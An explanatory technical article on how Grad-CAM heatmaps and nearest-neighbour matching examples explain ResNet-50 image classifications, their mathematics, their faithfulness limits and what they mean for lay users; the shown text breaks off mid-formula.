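# Grad-CAM heatmaps and matching examples as explanations of an image classifier for lay users

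## The classifier, the two kinds of explanation and their readers

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "boxer", "tiger cat" or "suspension bridge". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants are set by training on labelled photographs. They give no reason for the label. Researchers in explainable AI have built many methods for explaining labels, and two kinds of explanation are common for images. A heatmap colours the regions of the photograph that raised the label's score. Matching examples are photographs from the training collection that the network represents as similar to the new one. Developers were the first to use such methods, mostly to inspect their own systems. To find out whether the same explanations help people who have never studied machine learning, researchers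 have to test them with such people.

### From photograph to label

Much of this research uses a classifier called ResNet-50. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) described it as one of a family of networks with 18 to 152 layers. ResNet-50 usually sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the heatmap method of that name with a photograph of a dog and a cat. Before the network classifies a photograph like this one, software scales and crops it to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 150,528 numbers.

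The first layer is a convolution. It slides a small window across the image, multiplies the numbers under it by a set of constants called weights, and adds up the products. Each set of weights is called a filter, and the grid of sums it produces is a feature map. A large value in the grid marks a place where the image matches the filter's pattern. Filters in early layers tend to respond to simple patterns such as edges, while those in the last layers respond to parts of objects. The first layer has 64 filters and is followed by 48 more convolutional layers, in 16 blocks of three. As the photograph passes through the layers, the feature maps become smaller and more numerous.

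| Stage of ResNet-50 | Size of each grid | Number of grids or values | Layers with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 colours | 0 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 1 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 9 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 12 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 18 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 9 |
| Averaging | single values | 2,048 | 0 |
| Linear layer | single values | 1,000 | 1 |

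Each block adds its input $x$ to its result $F(x)$, so it outputs $F(x) + x$. The "residual" in the network's name refers to this shortcut. Kaiming He and colleagues had found that stacking more layers without shortcuts made networks worse. A plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.5% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 27.9% for a plain 18-layer one. Adding shortcuts reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0%.

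The last block outputs 2,048 feature maps, each with 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the image, although its value also depends on a wider area around the patch. The maps therefore keep a rough record of where things are. The network discards this record by averaging each map over its 49 cells, which leaves one number per map. These 2,048 numbers are the feature vector. A filter's response to a dog's muzzle in the top left corner adds the same amount to the vector as an equally strong response in the bottom right.

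One linear layer then turns the feature vector into 1,000 raw scores, called logits. For a class $c$ the logit is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_{c,k}\, f_k$$

where $f_k$ is the $k$-th number in the feature vector, $w_{c,k}$ is the weight that class $c$ gives to it, and $b_c$ is a constant. A final formula, the softmax, converts the logits to probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

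The class with the highest probability becomes the label, and an application that displays a confidence score usually displays this probability. The probability is relative to those of the other classes. A logit two points above another gives a probability about 7.4 times as large, whatever the two logits are, and the probabilities of the 1,000 classes add up to 100% even when the photograph shows something that belongs to none of them. High confidence does not guarantee a correct label. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that a person would not notice, and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, then gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999.

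The network learns its weights from the training set, which for ImageNet holds 1.28 million photographs with one label each. During training, a program compares the network's probabilities with the correct label and computes a gradient, a list of how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. After training, the weights stay fixed. Grad-CAM uses a second kind of gradient, which measures how much the logit for a class such as "boxer" would change if a number in a feature map changed slightly.

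ImageNet's labels are imperfect, which makes it harder to say whether a prediction is right or wrong. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel the validation photographs, which researchers hold back to measure accuracy, for 625 of the classes. About 38% of these photographs showed objects from more than one class, and about 4% showed nothing that any ImageNet label correctly describes. If a photograph labelled "sunglasses" also shows a T-shirt, a person may not consider the answer "T-shirt" a mistake.

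### Two explanations of one prediction

A Grad-CAM heatmap for "boxer" overlays the photograph of the dog and the cat with transparent colour, red over the dog and blue over most of the rest. A heatmap for "tiger cat" has its red over the cat. Each heatmap is computed for one class's score, and anyone can request one for a class the network did not choose. The method weights the last feature maps by the gradients of the class's logit and adds them together. The resulting heatmap shows which regions raised the score, but only coarsely, since a 7 by 7 grid is stretched over the whole picture. The cat's stripes, ears and body outline all lie under the same red patch, and Selvaraju and colleagues conceded that their heatmap located the cat easily but left unclear why the network had predicted "tiger cat" in particular.

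Matching examples instead show which known images the network treats as similar to the new one. For the same photograph, the display might show three labelled training photographs, say two of boxers on a sofa and one of a bulldog on a rug, whose feature vectors are close to that of the new photograph under some measure of distance. The reader sees a likeness but has to guess what it consists of, which could be the dog, the furniture or the lighting. The feature vector does not depend on the class being explained, so the matches are the same for "boxer" and "tiger cat" unless the designer restricts the search to one class. Other example-based methods pick training images by other criteria, such as which had the most influence on the network's weights.

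Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, put both kinds of explanation into plain words for users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds. In the heatmap caption, they wrote that the AI model "considers the red highlighted regions as evidence" for the named species. In the caption for the examples, they wrote that the model considers the photo being identified most similar to the photos of that species shown below it. The explanations were mock-ups because the researchers had no access to Merlin's network.

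Grad-CAM and matching examples are both post-hoc methods, meaning that people apply them to a network that has already been trained. The network uses neither the heatmap nor the matching photographs to make its decision, though both captions could leave a reader thinking that it does. ResNet-50 computes its 1,000 logits first, and deleting the explanation software would not change them. The network consists of about 25.6 million numbers and does not contain its training photographs, so whoever wants to show matching examples must store the photographs separately and run each one through the network to get its feature vector. Both explanations start from numbers that took part in the prediction, the last feature maps or their averages, but selecting, combining and displaying those numbers is a separate step that can go wrong. An explanation can therefore be misleading when the prediction is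 sound, or persuasive when the prediction is bad. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it reflects what determined the output.

### Lay users

A lay user is a person without training in machine learning, who may or may not know the subject of the images. An ornithologist may never have heard of a neural network, and an engineer who builds them may be unable to tell a wren from a sparrow. The same applies to images of dog breeds or of characters in an unfamiliar script.

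Kim and colleagues recruited their 20 Merlin users to separate knowledge of AI from knowledge of birds, and grouped them as low, medium or high on each. Seven knew little or nothing about AI, and two of those seven did not know that the app used it. Three of the seven were beginners at birdwatching, and two had years of experience or a job involving birds. Two of the AI specialists knew little about birds.

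A person reading an explanation uses knowledge of machine learning to understand what the highlighting means, and knowledge of the subject to judge whether a highlighted wing bar really separates one species from another. *See What I Mean?* (2025) breaks the reading of a heatmap into steps. Its example is an ImageNet photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, with a heatmap made by a method other than Grad-CAM. The viewer notices the most prominent red region, interprets it using what they know about heatmaps, and then combines this interpretation with knowledge of the network, the dataset and the explanation method. A lay user lacks most of the knowledge needed for the last step, even if they know a lot about fish.

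Designers tend to misjudge this gap. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) cites communication research which found that experts are poor at estimating what lay people know, and that overestimating it does as much harm as underestimating it. The paper concludes that explanations designed by experts almost never match the reader's actual level of knowledge.

### Three jobs for an explanation

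An explanation may have to help someone accept or reject a single prediction. The Merlin user has a photograph and the answer "Evening Grosbeak", and must decide whether to record it. Several of the people Kim and colleagues interviewed expected to use explanations this way. They would feel more confident if a heatmap fell on "the right things" and more doubtful if it fell on an artefact in the picture. Researchers can measure success by human-AI team accuracy, the share of final decisions that the person gets right.

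Another purpose of an explanation is to help people predict what label the classifier will give a new photograph and where it is likely to fail. Some Merlin users had already tried to work this out without explanations, by playing the app impersonations of birds or trimming a recording to see whether the answer changed. The corresponding test is forward simulation, in which people predict the classifier's output.

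People may also have to choose between classifiers. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers explanations from two networks, VGG-16 and the weaker AlexNet, and asked which network was more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. With Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant of the heatmap, the workers favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 on average, against 1.00 with an older method. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so the study is evidence that people could pick out the stronger network, but it did not test whether a heatmap would alert them to a wrong label. Zhang and colleagues used a similar task with three networks whose accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 56.5% to 84.1%. All three gave the same answers on the five test photographs, so participants could identify the best network only from the explanations.

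Users also have aims besides these. Fourteen of the 20 Merlin users wanted to learn from explanations how to identify birds on their own, while seven mentioned deciding when to trust the app.

### Comprehension, trust and satisfaction

Someone can fail at all three jobs and still like the explanation. Researchers test comprehension by what a person can correctly infer about the classifier from an explanation. Satisfaction is the feeling of having been well informed. Trust is a willingness to rely on the classifier when something is at stake. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), a companion study of Merlin, therefore first checked that users had at least a little to lose from a wrong answer.

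Satisfaction, trust and comprehension do not always go together. A person who sees red over the dog may feel satisfied with the explanation and trust the classifier more, yet have no idea what label it would return if a sofa hid half the dog. People's ratings of their own understanding are therefore closer to satisfaction than to comprehension. More trust is an improvement only where the classifier deserves it. Zhang and colleagues collected both self-ratings and task results from 120 participants. The participants rated their own comprehension, acceptance and trust by answering thirteen questions on seven-point scales. They also chose among three networks, a task with a right answer.

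Ratings can still show what people will tolerate. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024), people generally rated heatmaps above explanations made of named concepts. This finding is about preference and doesn't establish which kind of explanation would have helped them predict the classifier's output better.

### ResNet-50 as a test case

ResNet-50 became the usual test case largely because researchers already had it. A 152-layer relative was part of the entry that won the 2015 ImageNet competition, and the paper that introduced the family became the most-cited of the 21st century, according to a *Nature* analysis reported by Victoria Bela in the *South China Morning Post* in April 2025. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) observed in *ResNet strikes back* that residual networks were by then the default architecture in many studies and the baseline for new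 designs. However, the name ResNet-50 refers to an architecture rather than to one trained network. Wightman and colleagues listed ResNet-50s with ImageNet accuracies of 75.3%, 76.1% and 80.4% that differed only in how they were trained. Two studies of ResNet-50 may therefore have explained networks that had different weights and behaved differently.

There is also a technical reason to stay with the plain version. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) used it because Grad-CAM relies on gradients that researchers can trace through a standard structure. If a heavily customised network produced a confusing heatmap, it would be hard to tell whether the problem was in the network or in Grad-CAM.

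ResNet-50 is now well behind newer classifiers in accuracy. *MAPS* (2026) lists the standard downloadable version at 76.1% and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network of similar size, at 82.5%. For networks trained on ImageNet alone, *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a transformer, a design in which patches of the image exchange information, and 85.5% for the best convolutional networks. Extra training data raises accuracy further. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for a single linear layer on top of a network trained on other images. On their 625 classes, Kisel and colleagues measured 90.1% for EVA-02, a specialised transformer, and 76.4% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot model that was already old by then. GPT-4o's figure rose to 82.4% after they corrected the labels.

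*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) notes that researchers designed many explanation methods with convolutional networks in mind, and that transformers often need their own methods. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, people generally rated heatmaps made from ResNet-50 higher than those made from two transformer-based alternatives. The study suggests that the methods may favour ResNet-50 because researchers developed many of them on it.

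## Computing a Grad-CAM heatmap

Grad-CAM uses a network's last feature maps to show which parts of an image the score for one class came from. Selvaraju and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2017, a year after releasing a first version. It generalises class activation mapping, a method by Bolei Zhou and colleagues that works only for networks ending in an averaging step and a single linear layer. ResNet-50 ends this way, so the two methods produce the same heatmap for it, and a short derivation shows what the colours mean.

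### The procedure

The computation needs a trained network, a photograph and a class $c$. For ResNet-50 the steps are:

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the 2,048 feature maps from the last block. $A_{k,ij}$ is the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of the $k$-th map.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit $z_c$ with respect to each of these numbers.
3. Average the gradients of each map over its 49 cells. The result is the weight of that channel, $\alpha_{c,k}$.
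4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the 2,048 results cell by cell, which leaves one 7 by 7 grid, $M_c$.
5. Replace the negative values in the grid with zero.
6. Rescale the grid so that its smallest value is 0 and its largest is 1.
7. Enlarge it to 224 by 224 pixels, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values.
8. Translate the values into colours and lay them over the photograph.

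Steps 3 and 4 in symbols are

$$\alpha_{c,k} = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{k,ij}}, \qquad M_{c,ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{2048}\alpha_{c,k}\,A_{k,ij}.$$

The grid $M_c$ still has negative values, so we call it the signed map and use "heatmap" only for the finished picture.

Selvaraju and colleagues originally supported the method partly with tests on online workers. In one test, they showed 43 workers explanations from two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, for photographs that contained two kinds of object, and asked which of the two each explanation depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, an older method that marks individual pixels. Guided Grad-CAM is a sharpened variant of Grad-CAM. The test of which network was more reliable also used it, so neither result directly concerns the blurry coloured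 overlay that most people now call Grad-CAM.

### Why the map adds up to the score in ResNet-50

With the average of each feature map written out in full, the logit from ResNet-50's linear layer is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{k} w_{c,k}\,\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A_{k,ij}.$$

Each number $A_{k,ij}$ occurs once in the class score, multiplied by $w_{c,k}/49$, so its gradient is $w_{c,k}/49$ in every cell of the map and for every photograph. The channel weight $\alpha_{c,k}$ is the average of these 49 equal gradients, so it is also $w_{c,k}/49$. Class activation mapping uses $w_{c,k}$ itself, but the factor of 49 disappears when the software rescales the map. Selvaraju and colleagues proved this equivalence for any network that ends this way. Draelos and Carin (2020) name the ResNet family as an example in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. A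 programmer could therefore make the heatmap for ResNet-50 without computing gradients, by reading the weights off the last layer.

Swapping the order of the two sums gives the more important result:

$$\sum_{i,j} M_{c,ij} = z_c - b_c.$$

The 49 values of the signed map add up to the logit minus its constant. Each value is the amount that the features in that cell added to the logit or subtracted from it. The last block of ResNet-50 outputs no negative numbers, so wherever a channel is active, it raises the logit if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative.

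This is a stronger guarantee than most heatmap methods provide, but it covers only the last step of the computation, not the 49 convolutional layers before it. It applies to the logit of one class, whereas the label depends on all 1,000. It also does not predict what would happen if someone covered part of the photograph, because covering a region changes the features in many cells at once. The sum is exact only for the signed map, before the software removes the negative values.

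In other networks even this limited guarantee can fail. If the layers after the feature maps treat the top of the grid differently from the bottom, the gradients differ between cells, and a single average per channel is wrong for most of them. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested an extreme case. They trained a network similar to VGG-16 on ImageNet with the connections from the bottom nine of the 14 rows of its last feature maps fixed at zero, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels could not affect the output. They made two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in the usable part and another of the same class largely in the strip below. Grad-CAM still coloured the strip, which held on average about 22% of the heatmap's strength by the researchers' measure.

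HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin proposed, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the average gradient, and it left the strip blank. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM are identical at the last block of ResNet-50, so this error cannot occur there. Draelos and Carin also tested a variant of the smaller ResNet-34 without the averaging step, for which the two methods differ. They asked 42 online workers to compare pairs of heatmaps. For photographs of dogs, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area larger in 71% of comparisons and HiResCAM's in 14%. They also more often judged Grad-CAM's heatmaps better focused on the dog, although only HiResCAM's accurately showed what had entered the score.

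### A worked example

A network small enough to check by hand shows what the later steps do to a correct signed map. Suppose it has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, two classes and no constants:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The average of each map is 1. The class "dog" has weights 2 and −1, so its logit is 2 − 1 = 1. The class "cat" has weights 1 and 1, so its logit is 2, and the network labels the photograph "cat". The grid has four cells, so each channel weight is the class weight divided by four. In the table, a semicolon separates the top row of a grid from the bottom row.

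| Class | Logit | Probability | Signed map | After zeroing and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 27% | [2, 0; −0.5, −0.5] | [1, 0; 0, 0] |
| Cat | 2 | 73% | [1, 0; 0.5, 0.5] | [1, 0; 0.5, 0.5] |

Each signed map adds up to its logit, as it should. In the finished heatmaps, "dog" has a single red cell on a clean background, while "cat" has the same red cell and two paler ones. Someone who had to guess the label from the two heatmaps might well pick "dog" because its heatmap is tidier, but that is only because step 5 deleted the evidence against "dog" in the bottom row.

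The heatmap for "cat" is also a poor guide to why the classifier chose "cat" over "dog". Its reddest cell is the top left, but setting the features in that cell to zero raises the probability of "cat" from 73% to 88%, because the cat's logit falls from 2 to 1 while the dog's falls from 1 to −1. Setting the features in the two paler cells of the bottom row to zero instead changes the label to "dog", with a logit of 1 for the cat and 2 for the dog.

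### What each choice leaves out

Grad-CAM can compute a heatmap for any class, even one to which the network gives almost no probability. When VGG-16 labelled the altered photograph of a dog and a cat "airliner", it gave "boxer" a probability of about $10^{-20}$ and "tiger cat" less than $10^{-16}$. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the heatmaps for these two classes still located the dog and the cat correctly, and took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is fairly robust to such tampering. The result also means that a clear, well-placed heatmap does not show that the network gave the class a high probability.

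A Grad-CAM heatmap is also computed for one class at a time, without comparing it to similar classes. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, place Grad-CAM among the methods that address the question "Why Husky?" but not "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?". Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, illustrate this with a photograph of a blue grosbeak. The heatmap for its own species was nearly identical to the one for the grandala, another blue bird, because the blue body raised both logits. They then computed the gradients of $z_c - \gamma z_d$, where $d$ is the similar species and $\gamma$ sets how much of its logit to subtract (0.6 by default). The highlighting moved to the wings, where the two species differ. Their classifier was a linear layer on top of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions.

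Full subtraction, with $\gamma = 1$, resolves the puzzle in the worked example. The signed map for "cat" minus "dog" is [−1, 0; 1, 1], which adds up to the difference between the logits, and only the bottom row stays nonzero after zeroing. Subtracting the two maps after zeroing them would instead give the bottom cells 0.5 each, because zeroing would already have removed the dog's negative values. With 1,000 classes, someone also has to choose what to subtract. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) considers the mean of all the other logits, the largest of them, and a smoothed version of the largest.

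Another option is to explain the probability in place of the logit. As *Grad-CAM++* (2017) derives, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A_{k,ij}} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{k,ij}} - \sum_{m} p_m \frac{\partial z_m}{\partial A_{k,ij}}\right).$$

The sum subtracts the gradients of all the classes in proportion to their probabilities, so the map already compares the chosen class with its rivals. For two classes, it is the difference map multiplied by a constant. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) concludes that starting from the probability gives a more relevant contrastive explanation, and extends the approach to transformers. However, the map no longer adds up to any score a reader could be shown. Also, when the predicted label's probability is close to 1, the gradients are close to zero, and rescaling enlarges whatever remains.

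A less obvious weakness of single-logit maps is that part of every logit is arbitrary. Adding the same list of numbers to the weights of every class changes all the logits by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. In the worked example, adding 3 to both classes' weights for $A_2$ changes the logits to 4 and 5, but the probabilities stay at 27% and 73%. The probabilities for any other photograph would also stay the same. The heatmap for "dog", however, becomes [1, 0; 0.5, 0.5], which was previously the heatmap for "cat", and the one for "cat" becomes [0.5, 0; 1, 1]. Two networks that always give the same probabilities can therefore have different Grad-CAM heatmaps, although their difference maps are the same.

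Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, demonstrated this effect with layer-wise relevance propagation, another heatmap method. They assembled test images from photographs of several classes and measured the share of positive evidence that fell on the photograph of the right class. Two final layers with identical predictions scored 65.7% and 11.9%. When they trained final layers with binary cross-entropy, an error measure that does not allow this freedom, the heatmaps became more concentrated on the object. How a ResNet-50 was trained can thus affect its heatmaps as well as its accuracy.

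Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer, and an earlier one gives a finer grid, such as 14 by 14 cells at the 13th block of ResNet-50. But the gradients there vary from cell to cell, so averaging them loses information and the map no longer adds up to the logit. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail, and found that the maps got steadily worse at earlier layers.

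Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero so that the heatmap shows only what supports the class. Without this step, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted other objects. The step also removes all evidence against the class, so the heatmap is blank if every cell is negative. Reversing the sign of the gradients and repeating the procedure shows the opposing evidence. In the worked example, this highlights the two bottom cells for "dog".

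Rescaling removes the size of the contributions. The largest value was 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", but both are equally red in the finished heatmaps. A class with a tiny positive contribution somewhere gets as strong a red as one with overwhelming support, so the intensity of the colour cannot be compared between classes or between photographs. The usual formula, which Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, give as

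$$\frac{L - \min(L)}{\max(L) - \min(L)},$$

also subtracts the smallest value of the map $L$. If one cell contributed 5 and the other three contributed 4 each, the heatmap would show one red cell and three that look irrelevant. A designer who wants to keep this information can use the same scale for several heatmaps, or print the logit and the probability beside each one.

### What one cell covers

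Each cell of the 7 by 7 grid depends on much more of the image than the 32 by 32 pixels beneath it. In each of the last two blocks of ResNet-50, a 3 by 3 convolution combines every cell with its neighbours, so these two blocks alone spread information up to two cells, or 64 pixels, in each direction. Over all the layers, the area that can affect a cell is more than 400 pixels wide, wider than the photograph. Pixels near the middle of that area usually have the most influence, but a dog's head can still change the number in the cell over its tail.

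In the network with the blocked rows, Taimeskhanov and colleagues cut off nine of the grid's 14 rows (64%), yet only 24% of the photograph became unusable, because the remaining five rows drew on everything above that part. HiResCAM had the reverse problem in this test. Its heatmap was blank over 61% of the image, including a large area that did affect the output. A blank cell means that the features stored there did not raise the score, but the pixels under it may have contributed through a neighbouring cell.

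Enlarging the map makes it look more precise than it is. Bilinear interpolation spreads 49 values over 50,176 pixels, which gives the red patches their smooth edges. Even if an edge follows the outline of an animal, the network may not have detected that outline.

The map also does not show which feature in a region mattered. The red patch on the cat, for example, covers its stripes, ears and outline. Each cell's value is a sum over 2,048 channels, so contributions of 3 and −2 from two channels give the same value as a contribution of 1 from a single channel. Even with a perfectly computed heatmap, readers therefore have to guess which feature the network responded to, and they will tend to guess the one they would have used themselves.

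The missing information is available before step 4 adds the channels together. Selvaraju and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes, ranked its channels by their weights for a class, and named them using a separate technique that matches channels to labelled concepts. For "bookstore", channels that responded to books and shelves had high positive weights, and channels for sky, road, water and cars had negative ones. The names depend on how well the matching works. For one photograph labelled "elevator door", the description left out the channels that detected doors because they fell below the technique's threshold.

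### Other ways of making a heatmap

Three other common methods work on the pixels of the photograph instead of the last feature maps. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the class score falls. LIME hides many random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear formula that estimates how much each region matters to the score. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference image, often a black one, changes it gradually into the photograph, and adds up the gradients of the score for each pixel along the way. Occlusion and LIME need no access to the inside of the network and test directly what happens when part of the picture is missing, but they have to run the network many times, while Grad-CAM needs one run forwards and part of one backwards. The results of Occlusion and LIME also depend on what fills the hidden regions, and those of Integrated Gradients depend on the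 reference image. The methods do not always agree, so the word "heatmap" alone does not sufficiently describe what a person has been shown. Across 2,510 photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.261 between Guided Grad-CAM and occlusion, though this was higher than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation.

### What "Grad-CAM" means for a vision transformer

The name Grad-CAM specifies nearly the whole method for ResNet-50, but not for a vision transformer. A standard vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. It adds a class token, which belongs to no patch. Each layer then mixes information between all the tokens, and at the end the linear layer usually receives only the class token. Because a vision transformer has no feature maps in the original sense, anyone who applies Grad-CAM to it has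 to decide what to use instead, at which layer, which gradients to use as weights, and how to arrange the result as a picture.

To audit how researchers handle these decisions, Wall and colleagues searched for papers from 2021 onwards in two large open-access collections and one open-access journal, and screened about 550 candidates by hand. In 175 of them, researchers had applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a transformer. The team sorted these papers by the source each gave for its method.

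| Source given for the method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A justification, or earlier work that adapted the method to transformers | 26 | 15% |
| Such earlier work, without stating that the paper followed it | 18 | 10% |
| Only a software library | 17 | 10% |
| None | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 each presented a distinct adaptation, and the other 13 each followed one of these. The audit covers only certain publishers and one search in April 2026, so the percentages may not hold for the whole literature.

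These decisions visibly change the heatmap. Wall and colleagues calculated that a single standard transformer, ViT-B/16, allows well over 100 plausible heatmaps for the same photograph and class. They showed many of these for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier that the network had labelled correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, some its surroundings, and some looked almost like the negative of a good map. Some maps from the final layer were nearly blank. This is expected if the linear layer receives only the class token, because changing a patch token after the last mixing step then cannot change the score, so its gradient is zero. If researchers report only that they "used Grad-CAM", readers cannot tell whether they picked the most convincing heatmap, on purpose or not.

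Some transformers avoid most of this trouble. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, point out that the Swin transformer keeps its tokens in a grid that shrinks from stage to stage, much as the feature maps of ResNet-50 do. The output of its last stage can therefore replace the last feature maps. They applied Grad-CAM to a small Swin network that sorts images of silicon wafers by type of defect. Because the images were only 64 by 64 pixels, each heatmap was computed on a grid of just 2 by 2 cells.

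## Finding matching examples

A search for matching examples usually drops the grid of the last feature maps, which Grad-CAM keeps, and uses the feature vector instead. The search finds the training photographs whose vectors are most similar to the input's, called its nearest neighbours. The neighbours shown depend on several settings that users cannot see in the finished display.

### The basic search

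For ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the steps are:

1. Run each of the 1.28 million training photographs through the trained network and store its feature vector and label.
2. Run the new photograph through the network and keep its feature vector and predicted label.
3. Compute the distance between this vector and every stored one.
4. Sort the training photographs by distance.
5. Show the closest few with their labels.

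The first step is slow but happens only once. At four bytes per number, the stored vectors take up about 10.5 gigabytes. Comparing a new photograph with all of them takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, fewer than ResNet-50 uses to classify the photograph.

If the training set contains the new photograph or a near-copy, the best match is that image, which explains nothing. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) therefore discarded test photographs with duplicates in ImageNet's training set before running the user study in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*.

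The labels in step 5 normally come from ImageNet's annotators. ResNet-50 misclassifies some of its training photographs, so these labels can differ from the network's predictions, and a designer can select examples by either. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, used the predictions. Their ResNet-50 distinguished three species of wild bee, and users saw the three most similar training photographs that it had assigned to the same species as the input.

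### Which features to compare

The simplest search compares pixels, but it cannot explain the network because it does not use it. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, measured how often the closest training item had the label that a model predicted for the input. With Euclidean distance, the average was 62% for raw inputs, 85% for all of the model's hidden layers together, and 88% for the last hidden layer alone, which in ResNet-50 is the feature vector. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, also chose late features, after a pilot study found the last of the four main groups of layers in ResNet-34 most effective.

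The feature vector also has a mathematical advantage. If two photographs have vectors $f$ and $g$, their logits for class $c$ differ by

$$|z_c(f) - z_c(g)| = \Big|\sum_{k} w_{c,k}\,(f_k - g_k)\Big| \le \lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert f-g\rVert,$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Photographs with very close feature vectors must therefore have similar logits for every class. Closeness in pixels gives no comparable assurance. The altered photograph that VGG-16 labelled "airliner" was almost identical, pixel by pixel, to the original.

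A matching example helps only if it is close to the input. There is always a nearest training photograph, even when the input shows something outside the 1,000 classes, and a display without distances doesn't show how close the match is.

The last layer can also lose distinctions that matter to a reader. Hanawa and colleagues randomly grouped the classes of their datasets into two broad ones, so cats and frogs might share a label. They checked whether the closest training item came from the same original class as the input. With cosine distance, it did 64% of the time using the last hidden layer and 74% using all hidden layers together. Training a network to separate only two groups does little to keep cats and frogs apart in its last layer. Matching examples from a classifier with broad labels may therefore look stranger than those from a classifier with 120 dog breeds.

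A designer can also keep the grid and compare the feature maps cell by cell. This takes 100,352 numbers per photograph instead of 2,048 and makes the distance depend on position. For example, one 2-by-2 map might have a 4 in the top left and zeros elsewhere, while another has its 4 in the top right. Both average 1, so the distance between the averages is zero, but the cell-by-cell Euclidean distance is about 5.7. ResNet-50's last layer receives only the averages, so a search that compares averages uses the same information as that layer.

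### Euclidean and cosine distance

The two common measures are

$$d_{\text{Euclid}} = \sqrt{\sum_k (f_k-g_k)^2}, \qquad d_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k f_k g_k}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}.$$

Cosine distance depends only on the direction of the vectors, so (3, 1) and (6, 2) have a cosine distance of 0, although their Euclidean distance is about 3.2. Length carries some information, because doubling a feature vector doubles every logit apart from its constant term, which usually raises the network's confidence. Cosine distance can therefore match a photograph classified with low confidence to one classified with high confidence. The choice hardly mattered in the tests by Hanawa and colleagues, where the closest item had the predicted label 88.8% of the time with cosine distance and 88.0% with Euclidean distance.

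A third measure, the dot product, did much worse, at 57.9%. It is the numerator of the cosine formula, without the division by the vectors' lengths, so a long vector can score higher than an exact copy of the input. For example, the dot product of (3, 1) with itself is 10, but with (6, 2) it is 20.

The best score, 99.6%, went to the cosine similarity of two gradients of the kind used in training, one computed for the input and one for the training item. Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. A short calculation for the weights of the last layer suggests why it scores so well. There the similarity splits into two factors,

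$$\cos(p-e_y,\;p'-e_{y'})\cdot\cos(f,g),$$

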